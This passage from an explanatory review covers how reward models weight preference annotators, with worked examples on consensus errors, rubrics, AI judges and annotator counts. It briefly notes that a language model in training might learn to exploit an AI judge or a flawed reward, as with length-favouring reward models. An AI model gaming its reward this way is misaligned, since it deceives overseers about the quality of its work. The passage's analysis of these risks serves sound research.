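These gains are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the methods identified the more competent annotators. A language model judged the answers, so the benchmarks mainly measure that model's preferences. RGPO also raised the share of MultiPref pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%. Ties are dropped from training, so some of RGPO's benefit may come from removing unclear pairs, regardless of who labelled them. In one test on Arena-Hard, DPO scored 43.7%. Dropping the pairs on which annotators said they were least confident raised this to 45.2%, while the full method reached 46.6%.

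HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for a pair as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but the improvement on HelpSteer2 can't show that estimating individual people's competence helps.

RE-PO's largest reported gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral, came from a dataset without annotator identities. Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's, so the gain came from correcting individual labels rather than from weighting annotators differently. It also depended on the initial guess at reliability. A guess of 0.9 produced the 35.5%, while guesses of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 produced about 31%.

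Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers annotators' true reliability if the language model's predictions already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. In a controlled test, RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, but the test treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and used artificial noise for the added errors. It doesn't show what happens when the model and many annotators share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose.

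### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an annotator

A developer can also build differences between annotators directly into the Bradley-Terry model. The usual way is to multiply the reward gap by a factor for each annotator:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ(r(A) − r(B)))

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary model. A larger factor means the annotator's choices follow the scores more closely, and a factor of 0 means she chooses at random. A negative factor means she tends to choose the response with the lower score.

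In the example, if the expert's factor is 1 and the reward gap is 2.20, the model predicts that she will choose the better answer 90% of the time. Each of the others has a factor of about 0.18 if they are right 60% of the time, or −0.18 if the myth misleads them. The slope of the log-loss contains the same factor, so when the estimated gap is near zero, a label from the expert moves it about 5.4 times as far as a label from one of the others, which is also the ratio between their optimal voting weights. A model with the correct factors estimates the full gap of 2.20, whereas the pooled model estimated 0.

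Without those factors, pooled training fits an average annotator who, as *PEBS* (2026) points out, doesn't correspond to any real person. For example, when the four are each right 60% of the time, the better answer gets 66% of the vote, which matches neither the expert's accuracy nor that of the others.

RE-PO instead assumes that an annotator's choice is sometimes reversed. If this happens 10% of the time, she will get about 10% of even the easiest pairs wrong. This model suits misclicks, while a low factor suits someone who struggles to tell similar answers apart, because her errors become rare as the gap between the answers grows.

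Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn the annotators' weighting factors and the reward model together. Their method doesn't need two annotators to judge the same pair. Annotators gain influence if they agree with the model's scores as it learns, and lose influence if their choices seem unrelated to those scores. If annotators consistently disagree with the scores, the method reverses their choices. On four simulated control tasks, it beat an ordinary reward-learning method and two methods designed for noisy labels.

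Reversing annotators creates an ambiguity, however. If we change the sign of every score and every factor, all the predicted choices stay the same. We therefore cannot tell from the labels whether the expert is right and the others are misled, or the others are right and she is consistently wrong. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. Their method starts by trusting all annotators equally, so the larger group sets the initial direction. It chose the correct direction in about 99% of simulated cases with a reliable majority.

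The misled group fails that condition, so the method would have no good starting point. The expert's initial push towards the better answer exactly balances the other four's push towards the worse one. If the four were right 39% of the time instead of 40%, the first step would on average go the wrong way.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a reliability for each label instead of each annotator. The method trusts a label with a reliability of 1, ignores one with a reliability of one half and reverses one with a reliability of 0. When the researchers deliberately reversed between 10% and 30% of the labels, the trained model's win rate didn't fall as the proportion rose. The method also assumes that most labels are right.

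Luo and colleagues prove that when the true reward gap d is known and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even the best test of whether that single label was reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). For a pair that splits annotators 70 to 30, the error rate is 30%. Reliably finding every reversed label among 10,000 would require gaps of around 9.2, at which only about one annotator in 10,000 would choose the lower-scoring response. Few open-ended questions are that clear, so a method that reverses surprising labels will sometimes reverse a sincere and reasonable judgement.

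### When the consensus is wrong

Without gold labels, all these methods measure an annotator's competence by agreement with something inferred from the labels or predicted by the model. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid-Skene as "a popularity contest for labels", a description that fits well when annotators share an error.

Suppose the four non-experts all rely on the same website, give identical answers and are right 60% of the time. Dawid-Skene assumes that annotators make errors independently, so it estimates that the four are always right. Its inferred labels are therefore the website's answers, and it estimates the expert's accuracy at 58% because she agrees with those answers 58% of the time.

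The result is worse when the four are misled independently and each is right 40% of the time. The expert agrees with each of them on 42% of pairs, while any two of them agree on 52%. Starting from equal votes, Dawid-Skene eventually estimates that each of the four is right 60% of the time and the expert 10% of the time, so it reverses her votes. The table shows how often the final label would be right with unlimited data.

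| The four other annotators | Equal votes | Optimal weights, competences known | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 78.6% | 90% | 90% |
| Identical answers, right 60% of the time | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Independent, right 40% of the time | 49.0% | 90% | 10% |

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in simulations with one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On a set of four-choice science questions, a language model trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. One trained on all the labels without combining them scored 44.9%.

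REALM, their own method, scored 56.6%. It assumes that each annotator sometimes gives the answer the language model would predict and otherwise guesses at random, and it learns each annotator's share of non-random answers during training. In one test with real crowd workers and one label per comment, REALM raised the language model's accuracy at recognising personal attacks in Wikipedia comments from 84.7% to 92.4%. Ghiasvand and colleagues had made the task favourable by selecting the workers who agreed most and least with the gold labels. On another dataset, where trained annotators were of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

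REALM ranked annotators correctly in all 15 of the main tests of its expertise estimates, but the estimates themselves were much less reliable when questions had only two options. It gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time an expertise of 0.28 when the other two annotators were poor, and 0.44 when one of them was also right 90% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that a model prediction and a random guess are hardest to tell apart when there are only two possible answers. Their tests used classification and multiple-choice questions, but most preference labels also have two options, so developers should be cautious about using such estimates as voting weights.

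The simulation also made the two-option case harder by including an annotator who is right 10% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues call her "near-random", which is roughly true with four or five options. With two, reversing her answers would make them right 90% of the time, as good as the expert's. REALM can reduce an annotator's influence to zero but can't reverse her answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator by their own consistency. This would at least not penalise a lone expert, but it would give full weight to someone who consistently believes a myth.

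### Competence that varies by subject

The discussion so far has assumed that each annotator is as competent on one question as on any other, but a cardiologist may be no better than anyone else at judging French grammar. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey that the usual annotator factor stays fixed across all contexts.

Suppose half the pairs are medical and half are about grammar. The expert is right 90% of the time on medicine but only 50% on grammar, while the other four are right 60% of the time on both. The expert's average competence is 70%, so a single weight for her would be about 0.85. With that weight, only a unanimous vote by the other four can overrule her.

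| Weighting | Medicine | Grammar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 78.6% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
| One weight per annotator | 89.0% | 55.2% | 72.1% |
| Separate weights for each subject | 90.0% | 64.8% | 77.4% |

The single weight gains almost nothing over equal votes, because it gives the expert too much influence over grammar, where she is guessing. Separate weights gain nearly six percentage points.

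Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) named this difficulty in *The Expertise Problem*. They made the annotator's factor depend on the pair she was judging and tested the idea with four simulated annotators, each an expert on a different part of a task. For a simulated walking robot, choosing an annotator at random for each comparison gave an average final reward of 259, while choosing the one with the most relevant expertise gave 890. For a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the figures were 396 and 756, although results varied widely over the five runs.

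Some comparisons fell outside everyone's expertise. A chatbot developer would face a similar problem if one response was strong on medicine and the other on law. In the walking task, choosing pairs that were more alike raised the reward slightly, to 950. In the balancing task it lowered the reward, possibly because very similar pairs gave the learner little information.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm each annotator's true areas of expertise, so their results show how much such knowledge could help, but not whether anyone can obtain it. They thought this expertise would be hard to learn from people's answers. A follow-up paper, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), presents a method for choosing whom to ask when annotators differ in expertise, rationality and cost.

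REALM offers some evidence that a model can learn each annotator's expertise by subject if it is given the subject of each question. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators, each reliable on one of three question sets and poor on the other two. Estimating each annotator's expertise separately for each set raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%, close to the 64.8% it reached with perfect labels. In real preference data, someone would have to decide how to divide the questions into subjects, and each annotator would have to label enough questions in every subject.

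### Annotators who stand for other people

Nitzan and Paroush derived their weights for people with "identical objectives" who differ only in their ability to find the right way to achieve them. Annotators who want different things from a chatbot don't have identical objectives. If they form a survey sample or a panel with what Coyne calls authority, their votes should count equally regardless of how well informed they are, except for any weighting that corrects for over- or under-represented groups.

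Estimating competence from agreement causes a worse problem here. Suppose 70 members of a representative panel of 100 always prefer brief answers and 30 always prefer detailed ones. Pooled training would learn a reward gap of about 0.85 in favour of brevity. Dawid-Skene, starting from equal votes, would infer that the brief answer is always correct, the 70 are always right and the 30 are always wrong. Because someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, it would then count the 30 votes for detailed answers as further evidence for brevity, and the divided panel would appear unanimous.

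Huang and colleagues say that RGPO's latent label isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, and in a summary for general readers they accept that people may disagree because they have different standards. But RGPO still gives a lower reliability score to annotators who depart from the inferred label, whatever their reason. This makes sense for questions of fact, and for a developer's policy if the annotators mostly understand it. On matters of taste or values, it can treat a minority view as measurement error.

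In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) treat consistent dissent more carefully. Their method uses the pattern of agreement among annotators to estimate their reliability and to look for groups with different goals. A developer could then train a separate reward model for each group instead of reversing the minority's votes. In simulations with crowds of 7 to 15 people, the method's labels usually had fewer errors than majority labels when annotators' error rates varied a lot.

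The method still assumes that at least a slim majority shares the true goal, and it requires a record of which annotator gave each label, which many public preference datasets don't include. Even with identities, a developer can't tell from the pattern of votes why someone dissents. The expert grouped with four misled annotators disagrees with each of them on 58% of pairs, but someone with unusual tastes might disagree just as often.

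## Standards of quality that do not rest on annotators' preferences

When one annotator disagrees with the rest, the votes alone can't show whether that person is an expert or has unusual tastes, but a developer can sometimes find out in other ways. If the two responses are computer programs, she can run tests on them. If they are medical answers, she can have doctors list in advance what a good answer must contain. She can also write principles for an AI judge to apply, or measure what users do with the answers. People still have to choose the tests, list, principles or measurement, so these standards also depend on human judgement, though at a different point.

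### Tests, proofs and known answers

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares a response with a known answer or runs tests on it. The program usually returns 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. For a formal proof, it checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A confident tone does not raise the reward, because no annotator judges the response.

People still write the tests, though. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from the two simplest tests available, and a program could pass both and still be wrong. A proof checker confirms only that a formal statement is true, so a mathematician has to check that the statement has the intended meaning. The specialists who checked solutions for Multimodal RewardBench found that bad reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer.

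The larger limitation, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, is that the method works only where a verifiable ground truth exists. It can't assess qualities that no program can check, such as whether a letter of condolence is kind.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of things that a good response should do, often written for one particular prompt. Somebody, usually an AI judge during training, decides whether the response meets each item. A simple way to turn the verdicts into a reward is to take a weighted average:

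reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the response meets an item and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the item's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single item.

For the question about dangerous cleaning products, an expert might give a weight of 3 to naming bleach and ammonia, 2 to saying what to do if they mix, and 1 to telling the user to read the packaging. Response A, which explains the danger, meets the first two items and scores 5/6, or 0.83. Response B, the refusal, meets only the last and scores 0.17. If a cautious colleague adds an item with a weight of 6 for not describing how to produce a toxic gas, which only B meets, A falls to 0.42 and B rises to 0.58. The rewards change because the two people disagree about what to put on the list, even though neither has changed their mind about the facts.

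Early results from training on rubrics are encouraging. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, Chen and colleagues found that combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than either alone. Yuan and colleagues used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. Mehta and colleagues trained models of widely varying sizes on items written by experts, and the improvement carried over to tests the models hadn't seen. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies expert rubrics to AI agents. "Dense" here means frequent or graded feedback rather than a single verdict of pass or fail.

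Experts don't always agree on whether a response meets an item. The best figure is from Borgohain and Mariathas, who found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench. If every item had a right answer and two physicians erred independently, each would be right about 87% of the time, and would get at least one item wrong on about half of five-item rubrics. The physicians still agreed much more than the three psychiatrists who scored broad qualities such as empathy, though the two studies used different measures. The HealthBench figure also covers only the marking, and two physicians who agree on every verdict can still disagree about whether the rubric contains the right items.

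Rubrics can also be generated automatically instead of written by experts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes recent work on this, including generating rubrics from pairwise comparisons. If a model infers from annotators' preferences that good answers contain lists, the rubric item "uses a list" restates those preferences, even though it may look like an independent standard.

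### Written principles and AI judges

A developer can also give an AI judge general principles and let it work out what they require in each case. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built the reward-model benchmark *RMB* this way. GPT-4 read descriptions of helpfulness or harmlessness from earlier papers by OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, and listed five features that a good response to each prompt should have. It then scored each response on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues turned the scores into more than 18,000 pairs of responses, with one response preferred in each pair.

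Human judgement enters through the descriptions, and again when researchers check GPT-4 as a judge. Zhou and colleagues had three annotators compare the responses in 200 sampled pairs. GPT-4 agreed with them 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. This is about as often as the InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other, so GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for a typical annotator. The figures can't show whether GPT-4 or the annotators were right when they disagreed.

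Using one AI model as the judge may also favour related models. GPT-4o came first overall on this benchmark, whose labels came from an earlier GPT-4 model. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on helpfulness, so any such advantage didn't determine every result.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding when an AI judge is good enough to replace people. At least three people and the AI label the same 50 to 100 examples. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely that person's labels and the AI's labels match those of the remaining people. Because AI labels are cheaper, the test allows the AI a small shortfall. The AI passes if, with this allowance, it does at least as well as at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, and nine of the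 datasets had at least one model that passed.

The test improves on quoting an agreement rate and declaring it high enough. But its standard is the other annotators, so it can't detect errors they share. Suppose three annotators judge 100 pairs, get the same 80 right and make the same mistake on the other 20. An AI judge that gives the same answers, including the mistakes, matches them every time and passes. A judge that is right on all 100 pairs matches them on only 80 and would probably fail. If developers then use the first judge to label a million responses, the annotators' mistake becomes part of the reward wherever the same kind of question comes up.

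Calderon and colleagues also describe versions that compare the AI with a single expert or give better annotators more influence. These help if the expert judges correctly where the annotators make mistakes.

### Checking reward models against right answers

Researchers can also use an outside standard to audit a reward model trained on preferences. They take two responses to the same prompt, one correct and one incorrect, and check whether the reward model scores the correct one higher.

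*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a large benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from Arena users, and 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. For each of these prompts, one of four language models wrote 32 responses. The researchers discarded most prompts that the model nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered incorrectly, partly to exclude lucky guesses.

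They then used nine of the reward models to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation. Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models. The last column of the table gives each trained model's Arena score, estimated from those votes with a Bradley-Terry model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178 without this training.

| Reward model | Agrees with users' votes | Prefers the correct answer | Arena score after training |
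|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
| Always prefer the longer response | 59.8% | 46% | – |

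The rule in the last row, which uses only length, agreed with users more often than three of the nine reward models did. An engineer who looked only at the votes would rank it above Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters. But the rule was worse than a coin flip at finding correct answers, and on programming problems it chose the correct answer only 31% of the time.

For the actual reward models, accuracy on votes and accuracy on correctness are never more than five points apart, but the rankings differ. OffsetBias came eighth of nine on votes and second on correctness, while InternLM2 7B came fourth on votes and eighth on correctness. The comparison shows why one kind of accuracy can't substitute for the other, though these models are from 2024 and later ones may do better.

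Frick and colleagues found that agreement with users' votes predicted the results of training better than correctness did. The correlation with the Arena score was about 0.71 for votes and 0.60 for correctness. The difference is small for nine models, and both figures depend heavily on Athene 70B. Without it, they fall to about 0.55 and 0.33. The comparison also favours votes, because the final results are themselves votes from the same site. If the researchers had measured how many maths problems the trained models solved, correctness might well have been the better predictor. When they adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness didn't change.

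An auditor can use the same benchmark to test how a reward model holds up when a language model has more opportunity to exploit it. The auditor takes increasing numbers of responses to a prompt, up to 32, and each time keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If the reward model is reliable, the chosen response should be correct more often as the number of responses grows. On the programming problems, the chosen response was correct less often for many reward models, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong program that happens to score well.

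Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark, predict well how a reward model will perform when it picks the best of several responses, but they predict much less well how it will perform in reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models, so the benchmark could identify poor reward models but hardly separate decent ones from good ones. Other benchmarks had the same problem. *RewardBench 2* attributes it to the source of the responses, which can be either the language model in training or other models.

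An outside standard can be used in training as well as in auditing. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* uses one to decide how much each of the 155,577 Arena labels should count. The standard is a trusted set of 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and programming, labelled by qualified people or by automatic checks. The researchers calculated how slightly increasing each Arena label's weight would affect the trained reward model's loss on the trusted set, and raised the weights of the labels that lowered this loss.

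On separate comparisons from the same trusted source, the weighted reward model's loss was 0.578, 15% lower than with equal weights, so the equally weighted model's loss must have been about 0.68. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so with equal weights more than 150,000 users' votes had produced predictions barely better than that on technical questions. The reward model was very small, and a few overconfident mistakes can raise the loss a good deal, so it may have ranked the pairs better than the loss suggests. The method can give a label more weight even if most annotators disagree with it, which avoids a weakness of methods that estimate annotators' competence from their agreement, but it can only be as good as the trusted set.

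### A travel planner with several standards

Some tasks involve questions of both fact and taste, and a developer can apply a different standard to each. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for a travel-planning service run by Trip.com.

Rules first check whether a plan is feasible. The hotels and trains must exist in the company's database, the traveller must be in the right city, and a museum visit must fall within opening hours. A plan in the wrong format or with invented details receives −3 points, and one that breaks a commonsense rule receives 0. A plan that passes starts with 2 points and can earn more for quality, so no infeasible plan can outscore a feasible one.

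The quality score includes how busy each day is, whether nearby attractions are grouped together, and whether the plan fits the user's wishes. To decide how much each should count, Qu and colleagues recruited 203 professional travel planners and gave them pairs of plans for destinations they knew. Both plans in each pair had already passed the rules, so the experts could concentrate on quality. Three experts judged each of the 1,468 pairs, choosing one plan or saying that neither was satisfactory. Two experts agreed 71.7% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 59.0% of pairs.

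The researchers then searched for the weights that best reproduced the experts' majority choices. The resulting score matched the majority's choice 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well (60.1%) when simply asked to compare the two plans. Qu and colleagues argue that experts' inconsistency explains much of the shortfall, and estimate that the score reaches 82% of the level a human expert could achieve.

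That estimate seems too generous. The calculation assumes that the 60.3% is agreement with individual experts who are right 84% of the time. But the researchers measured it against majority labels, which would be right about 96% of the time under the same assumptions. Correcting for errors in those labels would raise the score's accuracy only from 60% to about 61%. The experts' judgements contain a good deal that these 13 weights don't capture.

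| Part of the system | What it can serve as ground truth for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility rules | Whether a plan is consistent with the database | Whether the database is right and the trip is worth taking |
| Experts' comparisons | Which feasible plan professional planners tend to favour | Which plan the traveller would enjoy more |
| Weighted quality score | Nothing by itself, since it only approximates the experts | Much of what the experts noticed |
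| Users' acceptance of plans | Whether users accepted the plan | Whether the trip went well |

For reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues used only the parts of the score that a program can calculate, because a language model might learn to exploit an AI judge. Experts still rated the open model's plans more favourably after training. They preferred GPT-5.4's plans in 70.1% of comparisons with the original open model, 54.9% after the open model had learned to imitate GPT-5.4's plans, and 47.7% after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from imitation. The experts compared only plans that had passed the rules, so their preferences can't show how much reinforcement learning improved feasibility.

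The company also measured how often users accepted the plans, the only standard here that doesn't depend on someone else assessing them. Users accepted 16.1% of 113,783 plans from the new model, against 7.35% of 425,784 from the commercial model it replaced. This is strong evidence that users found the new plans more acceptable, but weaker evidence that the reward was responsible, because the two systems also differed in other ways. Accepting a plan is still a preference, and users express it before travelling, when they can't yet know that the hotel is noisy or the connection too tight. To measure the quality of the trip, the company would have to follow up afterwards, and someone would have to decide whether missed trains, money spent or happy memories should count.

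### How many annotators each item needs

When no outside standard exists, a developer may still need people to evaluate a model. With a fixed budget, she can ask one person about each of 1,000 items or 20 people about each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) used simulations to test which gives more reliable results.

The researchers fitted the simulations to existing sets of human labels on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. One simulated model's answers had the same spread as people's. Another model was slightly worse because 30% of its spread came from random noise. They then looked for the smallest number of labels that could reliably show which model was better. The table gives that number and the number of annotators per item that gave the clearest result.

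| Human labels behind the simulation | Scoring against the majority label | Scoring against the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness in 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 labels, 1 per item | 250 labels, 40 per item |
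| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for general readers, says that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The paper it summarizes supports this if the aim is to capture the range of opinion. If the aim is only to measure how often a model matches the majority, one or two annotators per item were best in four of the five cases, and the money was better spent on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that judging documents once each gave steadier rankings than judging half as many twice.

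The very large numbers in the last column shouldn't be taken as recommendations. With 1,000 labels and 140 annotators per item, the test contains only seven items, and with 250 labels and 240 annotators it contains one. So few items can be enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same distribution, but seven prompts can't represent everything a real chatbot is asked about, from poems to tax returns to chest pain. The paper's results also depend on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, between one and eight annotators per item were best for measuring the full spread. They didn't collect new labels to test any of this, and none of the datasets contained preference pairs.

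Real annotators also judge many items each, which the simulation ignored. If a strict annotator judges 20 comments, her strictness affects all 20 labels, so they contain less information than labels from 20 different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real annotators along with their labels. For toxic comments, the number of labels needed to compare models on majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500, although one label per item was still best.

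For a reward model, the number also depends on whether the developer needs the winner of each pair or the size of the reward gap. On a pair that splits annotators 70 to 30, it takes about 80 votes to estimate the split to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. If the developer wants an average score, a standard formula gives the number from ρ, the correlation between two annotators' scores for the same item. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of language models' drawings, aims for a reliability of 0.75, which requires at least

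k = 3(1 − ρ) / ρ

annotators per item. Using cautious estimates of ρ from a pilot, this came to 12 annotators for creativity and 8 for whether people could recognise the drawing. If the psychiatrists' agreement scores stand in for ρ, the same target would take 8 psychiatrists for the quality they agreed on most and 32 for how clearly a chatbot stated its limits.
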